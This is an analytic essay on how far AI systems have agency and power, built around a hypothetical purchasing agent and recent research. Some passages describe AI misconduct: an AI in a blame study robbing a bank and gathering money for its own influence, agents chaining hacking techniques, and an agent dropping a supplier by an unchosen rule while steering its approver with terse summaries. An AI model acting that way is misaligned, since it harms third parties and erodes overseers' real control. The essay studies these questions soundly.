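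Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025; working paper, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities involved in agency: representing the surroundings and the available options, having goals, assigning expected values to options, choosing between them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this without outside control. These capacities work together, so that a system that expects a result can notice when its expectation is wrong and learn by acting. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency because it only triggers a fixed response. A sponge larva that swims towards light and dodges threats has a little more, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, so long as we remember how limited they are.

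*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system works without direction. Efficacy depends on how much the system can affect its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity rises as a system breaks goals into parts and balances them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The chatbot row below uses the paper's scores for ChatGPT-3.5, one of several systems it scored. The other two rows apply its definitions to a thermostat and to the purchasing agent.

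| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1: one automated task | 3: minor effects, but on a physical room | 1: one goal, pursued directly | 1: one task |
| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | 2: answers alone, but needs prompts and checking | 2: affects the world through its readers | 3: handles complicated requests | 3: many kinds of task |
| Purchasing agent | 4: completes orders alone up to €50,000 | 3: lasting effects, mostly through suppliers' staff | 4: balances price, stock and delivery | 2: a group of related tasks |

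Some of these scores are debatable. The thermostat arguably deserves a higher autonomy score, since it never needs help with its single task. A current chatbot would probably score higher on goal complexity than ChatGPT-3.5, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel marked down for lacking the reasoning steps that newer models use. The purchasing agent scores lower on generality than the chatbot because its tools and instructions confine it to buying, although the same language model could run both.

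Under Dung's rule for comparing whole profiles, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The purchasing agent therefore has more agency than the thermostat. The rule does not rank the purchasing agent against the chatbot, which is more general. It also does not rank the chatbot above the thermostat, which scores higher on efficacy because it heats a room without anyone's help. Without the efficacy column, the chatbot would rank above the thermostat because it scores higher on every other dimension.

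So it matters whether the profile should include impact on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent. They mention empowerment, or how much an agent's actions can determine what happens later, as one measure of this influence. On their account, more power means more agency by definition. If the factory raised the purchasing agent's spending limit from €50,000 to €5 million, its efficacy score could rise, and its agency with it, although nobody had changed the model or its instructions.

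Dung also includes impact, but he considers whether it is direct rather than how large it is. Raising the spending limit would not change the score he gives, but removing a manager's approval step would. He would say that a chatbot that persuaded a million voters still lacked efficacy, because people did the voting, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would count that influence. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has diminished agency in this one respect.

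Chai and Railton introduce agency as a capacity to act upon the world, but none of their seven capacities measures impact. A system that planned and learned very well inside a sealed simulation could score as high as one with access to a bank. Because their list defines agency without including impact, it is better suited than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's to studying whether agency leads to power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote theirs to help regulators, who have good reason to consider a system's abilities and its reach together.

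### Mr Jones, his sprinkler and a timer

A profile is of little use unless we can tell goal pursuit from behaviour that happens to produce a good result. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a causal test in *Discovering Agents*. They say that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this test.

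MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the idea with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. Let S be whether the sprinkler is on and G be whether the grass is green, so that S influences G. Each variable has a mechanism that determines how it gets its value. The mechanism for S, written S̃, is Jones's watering policy. The mechanism for G, written G̃, is the way the grass responds to water.

Suppose the grass stays green with probability 0.9 if Jones waters it and 0.2 if he doesn't. A green lawn is worth 1 to him, and watering costs him 0.1. The expected values are

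watering: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

not watering: 0.2

so he waters every morning at six. His neighbour has the same grass and a timer that opens the valve every morning at six. S and G take the same values in both gardens, and we could watch for months without seeing a difference.

To find one, we intervene on G̃ by replacing both lawns with a hardy grass that stays green with probability 0.9 whether or not anyone waters it. Watering is still worth 0.8 to Jones, but not watering is now worth 0.9. Once he learns about the new grass, he stops watering, but the timer still opens the valve.

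| | Original grass | Hardy grass | Does G̃ influence S̃? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Jones | Waters | Stops watering | Yes |
| Timer | Waters | Waters | No |

Jones needs a chance to find out that the turf has changed. If we changed it overnight and he watered it the next morning, we would learn nothing about his goals.

A further experiment can separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

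0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. Now make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. Once it has learned this, it should head left in order to end up on the right. Finally, deliver the cheese without regard to where the mouse is standing. If the mouse no longer adjusts to changes in the ice, then its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

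A thermostat fails the causal test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers pass when taken together. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most reinforcement learning systems. The training process would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but the trained system usually does not adapt once engineers freeze it. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

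Suppose suppliers start raising their prices whenever a buyer mentions a cheaper rival. A script that always mentions a rival would keep doing so. The purchasing agent would have the higher prices in its record of earlier messages, and a capable language model would probably change its approach. The model's stored network may be as fixed as a thermostat's wiring, but the text it receives changes at every step. MacDermott and colleagues put language models at the top of a scale of adaptation taken from Dennett, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt.

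The test also helps explain power, because it separates the influence an agent pursues from its side effects. When the purchasing agent ordered 20,000 seals, it got a lower price and a rival supplier shut a production line. The agent would have reason to stop sending counter-offers if they had no effect on prices, but it would probably have bought the same seals even if its orders had no effect on the rival's production. It therefore pursued the lower price, and the closure was a side effect, though the closure may have mattered more to the people involved. MacDermott and colleagues include influence among their dimensions of agency but treat adaptation as the most important.

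A system's design does not always show which kind of influence it has. Some researchers proposed that a recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this removes the incentive depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to records of how people behaved after seeing recommendations, a change in how content affects opinions would change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends. The system would then still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

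To use the test, experimenters must be able to measure and alter the mechanisms. The proof that the test finds every agent and nothing else assumes that agents choose optimally in every situation. The test can also mistake two agents with a shared goal for one, which is a problem for teams of AI agents.

### Agency relative to a frame

Both groups acknowledge that whether a system has agency also depends on which variables the modeller includes. MacDermott and colleagues note that if Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but split normativity into having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to it. They argue that to apply any of these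 four conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself does not settle.

To decide whether a system has individuality, we have to choose where to draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Likewise, we can draw the purchasing agent's boundary around the language model alone or include the harness and its tools. The model alone produces only text and doesn't make payments. To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, we have to choose which causes to include in our causal model.

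Goals are harder to define usefully, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C does what it should if its goal is to output 20°C. Similarly, if every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal. We can rule out such goals only by adding a principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Adaptation is also ambiguous, because a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

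Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that their account makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead looks for agency in how a system processes information.

I don't think the objection succeeds. A passenger on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once we choose a model that includes the grass and how it responds to water, anyone who runs the experiment will find that Jones adapts and the timer does not.

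However, Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which their argument doesn't establish. The purchasing agent may have several sensible boundaries without all boundaries being equally good. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could supply a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Such a rule would let us dismiss the idea that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof of their claim, to future work.

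Their argument does show that "Is the purchasing agent an agent?" is an incomplete question, because it doesn't specify what the purchasing agent includes. If one person counts only the frozen network and another also counts its tools and its growing record of messages, they may give different answers without disagreeing about any fact.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A model can fail at a task because it is unable to do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

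GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is what random choices would score, and R* is what the model would score if it made full use of its capabilities. For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and its abilities should allow 18 cm. Then GD is 2/3. A clumsy model that does its best can score 1.

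Estimating R* is the difficult part. The researchers used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. They first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. Then they simulated how well it would choose blocks for a tower if it measured them with the same care. Other tasks required it to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

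Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead without doing so.

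The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities should have allowed. These models are old now, and the result may not hold for current ones. A low score is also ambiguous because the measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal effectively.

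A model may also fail because it is mistaken about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility by looking inside a model as well as at its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid. On the smallest grids, 7 by 7, 97.3 percent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. All of its moves were optimal on grids without walls, but only 66.6 percent were optimal on the most maze-like grids.

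Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than following habits tied to particular layouts. It could also handle intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In another test, with two equally short routes to the goal, it took the one with a useless key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. Like the rat that keeps pressing the lever, the model sometimes moved towards something that no longer served its goal.

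Researchers trained probes to reconstruct how the model represented the grid from its internal activity. The resulting maps were about 70 percent accurate and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures of goal pursuit may have been mistakes about the surroundings. But with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit a slightly different map by chance.

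A bigger problem for this interpretation is that the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to blurring in the maps. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the reconstructed grid gave the better fit, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right. They then changed the model's internal activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, and its moves stayed the same. The map may therefore be present in the model without guiding its moves.

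## Who holds the power when an AI system acts

A bailiff who carries off a debtor's furniture is acting, but the power she uses belongs to the court that sent her. Similarly, even if the purchasing agent pursues low prices flexibly enough to count as acting, its power over the suppliers might belong entirely to the factory. Many writers think that AI in general is an instrument, and that whatever power it has belongs to the people and companies that build, own and deploy it. Others think that some AI systems now hold power themselves.

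### Capability is not power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a widely read version of the instrument view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this passage and disputes it. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful. A newsletter essay, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, identifies this assumption as the central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can decide how much power a capable system gets.

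*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

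The purchasing agent would have reached the factory in the same way. A developer trained the language model, another company built a purchasing product around it, the factory's staff learned what to ask of it, and the directors changed the firm's rules so that software could sign orders. The €50,000 limit is part of the factory's payment system, so making the model more capable would not raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power are external like this one, and should be, because a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

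*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that real-world power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you than from being good at solving problems. Patel's example is Donald Trump, whose power does not come from being the best problem-solver on Earth. In Patel's view, training a model to write better code does not directly give it authority or trust, though he accepts that an AI system could seek power.

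But people often trust those who perform well. If the purchasing agent saves the factory money for a year, the directors have a good reason to raise its limit to €200,000. More capable agents would then gain more power through a series of sensible human decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the directors were free to refuse each time. However, they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and people who can keep power may still hand it over.

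The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that people could keep control of AI systems indefinitely. It accepts that auditing and monitoring are useful while AI systems are close to human ability, but not that they would restrain a much more capable system. Ordinary cybersecurity can assume that a spam filter isn't trying to harm its users, but an intelligence agency can't assume the same about its staff, so it checks their loyalty as well as protecting its computers. This is an objection to relying on control in the long run, and it gives no reason to think that the purchasing agent, which a manager can switch off, holds any power of its own today.

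### AI as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the idea that large models are agents and group them instead with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses many facts about what people make and want into one number, which a buyer can use without knowing those facts. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing and lets people rearrange it in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers. It seems like a conversation with one character because people find large social systems hard to think about and tend to imagine them as agents.

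On this account, the important questions about power concern people. Writers and others who produce information have long wanted to be paid well for it, while publishers and others who distribute it have wanted to get it cheaply. Farrell and colleagues warn that because a few companies own the large models, they may be able to take most of the gains at other people's expense.

Their article was mainly about models that produce text and images. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, extends the account to AI agents, summarising a piece that he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote for the *Economist*. Farrell and Shalizi compare a language model to the illiterate singers of 1930s Yugoslavia whom the scholar Albert Lord described. These singers learned names, stock situations and poetic conventions, and used them to rebuild epics of many thousands of lines at each performance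 rather than memorising them. A language model has learned the conventions of much of written culture, including its practical knowledge. In an AI agent, the model works the results of its tool calls into a continuing story. According to Farrell, AI agents do this when they try out mathematical ideas until a proof passes a computer check, or string together hacking techniques until they get into a system.

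On this account, the purchasing agent continues a story about a diligent buyer, using everything it has learned about buying. The harness makes parts of the story come true by paying people.

This describes well how such a system can do so much without our having to suppose there is a person inside, but it is less helpful on who holds the power. Farrell allows that the system acts out its narrative on the world, and even that it can become a "self mobilizing myth". Markets and bureaucracies are also odd examples of instruments, since nobody wields a market as they would a tool. Farrell and Shalizi say in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that these older systems have nothing that could reasonably be described as intentions, yet often look monstrous to people at the wrong end of the power relations they create. So denying that AI is an agent does not mean that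 its owners hold all of its power, since some of that power may have no agent behind it.

### When an AI system might hold power itself

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) treats power over people as a relation between agents. He prefers to say that social structures, such as a legal system or a set of gender roles, give some agents power over others, while some theorists say the structures themselves can also have power over people. His "automatic authorities" are automated systems, such as search engines and loan-approval software, that people use to exercise power over others.

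Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how substantial and robust its effects on someone are. Scope is how much of the person's life and how many of their choices it affects. Concentration depends on how many people the same holder has power over. The purchasing agent has a high degree of power over a supplier that depends on its orders, but the scope is narrow because the power affects little beyond the supplier's business. The power is also not very concentrated, because the agent has only a few dozen suppliers.

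Automation can increase all three. A bank that has to send debt collectors after a borrower who misses a car payment may never get its money. If software disables the car until the borrower pays, the penalty is almost certain, and the bank has more power over the borrower even though the law and the debt are the same. Concentration can also make tiny effects important. A system that can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a percent has negligible power over any one voter, but it could decide the result in an evenly divided electorate.

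A defender of the instrument view can accept all of this, because the bank holds the power over the borrower. Lazar agrees for systems that merely apply programmed rules or that their designers or deployers effectively control. But if a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale that nobody can effectively control, he thinks the system itself may exercise power. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, but he adds that this does not make them conscious or morally responsible.

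It isn't obvious what "could do otherwise" means for software. I think the best reading is that a system could do otherwise if it would have acted differently had its action led to different results. This borrows from the causal test that separated Mr Jones from his neighbour's timer. It is a better reading than one based on randomness, because a language model that picks its words partly at random could have written something else only in the sense that dice could have landed differently.

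The chatbots are also a less clear case than Lazar suggests. He says himself that when OpenAI's models refuse requests that break the company's terms, the company is using them to govern its users, so the refusals look like OpenAI exercising its power. His argument is stronger for the millions of answers that OpenAI neither dictates nor reads, in which the model selects what to mention and leave out.

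Lazar thinks that power, even when it produces good results, is justified only if the right people exercise it in the right way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would weigh privacy against public health. Lazar objects that this decision belonged to democratic health authorities, even if the companies weighed the two well. If an AI system that nobody effectively controls makes a choice like this, no one with the authority to make the choice has made it.

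The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues more bluntly that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he contrasts it with knives and bombs, which do not decide whom to kill. The contrast is real, but it isn't enough to establish Lazar's conclusion, because a bailiff also makes decisions, such as which chair to seize first, while the power still belongs to the court.

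### AI as a fourth kind of actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that governments should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Their claim is about how such systems function, not about whether AI has a mind or should have legal personality. In their account, the law came to treat companies as actors because people were already negotiating with them, regulating them and holding them to account, and no one first had to show that a company had a soul.

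By their test, something functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around what it does, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. For example, a bank freezes an account because its fraud-detection system raised an alarm, and hiring managers consider only the candidates who passed an automated screening. Markets do not qualify, because they have no clear boundary and make no decisions that anyone can trace to them.

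Under this test, whether the purchasing agent counts as an actor depends on whom it is dealing with. It counts as one for a small supplier, which has to send its offers in the form the agent accepts and has nobody else to ask. It probably doesn't for a large steel company whose sales director can call the factory's owner.

The test also seems too easy to pass. Drivers organise their behaviour around traffic lights, treat red as an order and cannot override it, but the power belongs to the city. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could exclude traffic lights by pointing to four qualities they attribute to AI actors: these systems combine information from vast numbers of sources, contain built-in value judgements, work in ways that even their operators cannot fully interpret, and become hard to remove once an organisation depends on them. But a tax code also contains value judgements, and a search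 index also combines many sources. The last two qualities matter more, because an owner who can neither understand a system nor do without it may not effectively control it. The argument then depends on the same question as Lazar's.

Farrell and colleagues also mention that companies can have a kind of legal personhood, but they take it as an example of how easily people treat social technologies as agents. The two groups could agree about how banks, drivers and job applicants respond to AI systems. Those responses may be a good reason for regulators to pay attention to a system, but they cannot show that its power is its own. People also have to respond to a bailiff, whose power comes from the court.

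### A supplier dropped for a reason nobody chose

Suppose the small supplier that sells four-fifths of its output to the pump factory has always delivered on time and at a fair price. One month the orders stop. An engineer searches the purchasing agent's logs, runs some tests, and finds that the agent has been passing over suppliers who are slow to answer messages. The supplier's owner works at a lathe until six and reads her email in the evening. Nobody at the factory, the software company or the model's developer chose this criterion, and it doesn't reduce costs. Perhaps the model learned it from advice on procurement in its training data.

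A defender of the instrument view would say the factory dropped her. The factory let the software choose suppliers, it keeps the savings, and it could take the job back. On this view, the factory is responsible even though nobody foresaw the reason. If the factory drew lots each month to decide whom to buy from, nobody would foresee or choose the result, but the factory would still hold the power over suppliers.

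The comparison shows that unpredictability alone does not transfer power from an owner to a machine. Suppliers can, however, influence the purchasing agent's choices, which they could not do with a lottery. Once they learn of the agent's habit, they will start watching their inboxes. If the probability that a supplier answers within an hour rises from 0.3 to 0.8, Dahl's measure of power is the difference, 0.5, even though nobody at the factory wanted faster replies. The agent also meets two of Lazar's conditions. It has a substantial effect on the supplier, and it would have kept ordering from her if she had quickly sent the reassurance it was looking for. The remaining question is whether the factory effectively controls the agent.

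The two views mean different things by control. Defenders of the instrument view usually mean that the factory can end the whole arrangement by switching the purchasing agent off. Lazar's condition is more naturally about governing what the system does while it is running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why an owner may have the right to approve decisions without really governing them. Reviewers need adequate information, competence and time, and they must be able to refuse in practice. A system may also influence the person who has the right to decide. For example, if the agent reports only "supplier responsiveness risk: high", a manager who knows nothing about the lathe will probably agree.

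The table applies Lazar's conditions to three ways of running the factory. On the instrument view, the factory holds the power in all three.

| How the factory works | Can someone find the reason and reverse the decision? | Who has power over the supplier, by Lazar's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer investigates whenever the agent drops a regular supplier | Yes, in an afternoon | The factory |
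| A manager approves 300 decisions a day from one-line summaries | Possibly, but he rarely does | Mostly the agent, though the factory could take control back by hiring reviewers |
| The factory has dismissed its buyers, and only the agent knows the suppliers' prices and records | Not without halting production | The agent, until the factory ends the arrangement |

A defender of the instrument view could argue that the factory in the last case put itself in this position by dismissing its buyers. That is a good reason to hold it responsible, but people can be responsible for things they no longer control. For example, a man who lets his dog off the lead near sheep is responsible for what it does even after it stops obeying him.

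The agent and the factory can both have power. A human purchasing officer, for example, has power over suppliers while her employer has power over her. The remaining dispute is about whether software can hold power as the officer does. Someone who thinks that acting requires a mind or a living body will say that it can't, and that the power over the supplier belongs to the factory, which has stopped keeping track of how it is used. Someone who thinks flexible goal pursuit is enough will say that the agent has power over the supplier, and the factory has power over the agent. Both can agree that the supplier should complain to the factory, and that until somebody there listens, answering her email sooner would help her more.

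On balance, an AI system's discretion is still its owner's power, even if the owner did not foresee it, as long as the owner could discover and correct it with reasonable effort. When the owner can no longer do that, the phrase "the factory's power" describes who should answer for the decision better than it describes what is influencing the suppliers.

Anyone who holds the instrument view also has to specify which owner holds the power. If forty pump manufacturers buy through the same model, the supplier could lose all of them at once because of its bias against slow replies. No single manufacturer could do that to her. Lazar describes something similar in the American courts, where several jurisdictions used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The company behind it favoured one understanding of fairness over another, and that choice affected thousands of cases.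 In the supplier's case, the developer could remove the bias from the next version of the model, but only if somebody noticed it.

### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people divide causation and blame between an AI system and the humans around it. In five online studies, almost 700 people in Britain and the United States each read a story in which an AI system and a human user both contributed to the hacking of a fictional bank, and rated everyone involved on scales from 0 to 100. In the basic version, a user called Henry Brown asks the system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to rob the bank. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses and Brown 42.

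The second study varied whether Brown or the system chose the goal and the means. In one version, Brown told the system to hack the bank. In another, he named only the goal, as before. In the last, he merely mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign, and the system decided to gather money to increase its own influence.

| Who chose the goal and the means | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
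|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The ratings changed a lot when the AI could choose the means, but almost no further when it could also choose the goal. The purchasing agent is like the middle case, since the factory told it to buy cheaply and it chose the means. If these results carry over, people would see the agent as more of a cause of the supplier's trouble than the manager who wrote its instructions.

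Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, much like Dahl's comparison of probabilities. When Brown ordered the hack, the estimates for him and the AI did not differ significantly, but participants still rated him as much more of a cause. They seem to have considered who was directing whom as well as how much each contribution affected the outcome.

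People also judged humans more severely than AI systems in the same role. In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and a human carried out the hack. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to rob the bank, the human scored about 92 for causation and the AI less than 30. Brown had scored 51 for giving the same vague instruction.

The fourth study added the system's developer, who had either ignored a warning from security tests or failed to run them. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause as Brown when Brown ordered the hack, and about as much a cause as the AI when the AI chose the means. Adding the developer lowered Brown's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. This counts against the worry that people will stop holding humans responsible once an AI system seems to act by itself, though they may hold the developer responsible rather than the user.

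In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, the tool scored 78 for causation and the model 69. Brown's score fell to 25, half his score when the AI was a single system, although he had done the same thing. A company could therefore make its customers, or itself, look less responsible just by describing its software in more detail.

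These studies measure opinions about causes and blame, and a person can cause a loss without having much power. The wording may also have influenced participants who read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously," claims that many philosophers dispute. The ratings are better evidence of how a jury might react to such a description than of who held the power.

### A code of conduct for an instrument

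Company policy often combines the two views. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

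Microsoft's code is meant to keep power with people, which fits the instrument view, but its form as a code of conduct fits the other view better. A forklift truck doesn't need a code of conduct because it can't find a way around a rule. Microsoft's code is useful only if its models have some discretion that the company cannot check decision by decision.

According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive argued in October that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. An insider's power comes from the access the company gives her, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but she can use that access in ways the company never intended.

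Stopping a model mid-task would help if the purchasing agent were about to pay a fraudulent invoice. It would not have helped the supplier with the lathe, because the agent had stopped sending her orders and there was no task to interrupt. Someone at the factory would have had to notice and ask why.

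## Which thing acts when many AI agents work together

To find out why the supplier with the lathe lost her orders, someone at the factory would first have to find out which thing dropped her. Until now, "the purchasing agent" has meant one model running in one loop. Suppose the factory replaces it with fifty copies, one for each type of pump it makes. The copies have the same model, instructions and limit of €50,000 an order, but each keeps its own record of messages. One week, all fifty find that the same foundry has the cheapest castings, and each orders €40,000 worth. Together they have spent €2 million and taken the foundry's spare capacity for the year, so a rival pump maker can no longer buy there.

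Whether anyone bought up the foundry's capacity depends on what counts as the actor.

| Candidate | What it did that week | How far its power reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, a stored file of numbers | Produced text, for this factory and every other customer | Everywhere it runs, but only through what people connect to it |
| One running copy, with its own record of messages | Chose the foundry for one type of pump | One fiftieth of the factory's buying |
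| The character "Marta Klein", who signs every email | Bargained with the foundry fifty times | As far as suppliers trust the name |
| One copy together with its tools | Signed one order and paid €40,000 | €50,000 an order |
| The fifty copies as a group | Took all the spare capacity, if the group is one actor | €2.5 million in a round of orders |
| The factory | Became the foundry's largest customer, perhaps without noticing | Everything the copies can do, plus the ability to switch them off |

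If one copy had bought elsewhere, the foundry would have lost only 2 percent of the money. The trained model, which other manufacturers may also use, can't pay for anything on its own.

The character is an odd candidate for the thing that acts, but suppliers deal with it. On Monday, a copy writing as Marta promises to pay a supplier within thirty days. On Wednesday, another copy, which has no record of the promise, refuses to pay. The supplier will say that Marta broke her word, although no single copy both made the promise and broke it.

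In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will have to answer "Which AI Did It?" before it can hold anyone accountable for harm. AI agents have no bodies, and they can copy, split, merge and vanish. Even a "single" AI agent is often several instances based on different models.

The group is the hardest candidate to assess. Having more effect than a single copy doesn't make fifty copies an actor together, since fifty raindrops also have more effect than one and are not an actor.

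### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of group agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List sets out three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It must also be able to interact with its environment to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

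These conditions don't include consciousness or a living body. They also don't require an agent's parts to be agents, so an organised group of language models might be able to act even if a single model can't.

A crowd leaving a stadium fails the test because it has no beliefs or goals of its own, even though the people in it have beliefs about where the exits are and want to get home. The fifty copies were a crowd in this sense. Each had a record of its own order, but nothing kept track of the total, and the orders would have been the same even if €2 million had been far too much. If anyone bought up the capacity, the factory did, unintentionally.

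Cooperation isn't enough for group agency. List says that when workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, the individuals are still the ones who act, even if they share intentions. Conversely, the members of a group agent may disagree bitterly about what it should do. List's main question is whether we need to treat the group as an agent to explain its behaviour. If we do, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think it really is one, just as physicists' need for gravity in their explanations is a reason to believe in gravity. Economists explain firms by treating them as agents, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

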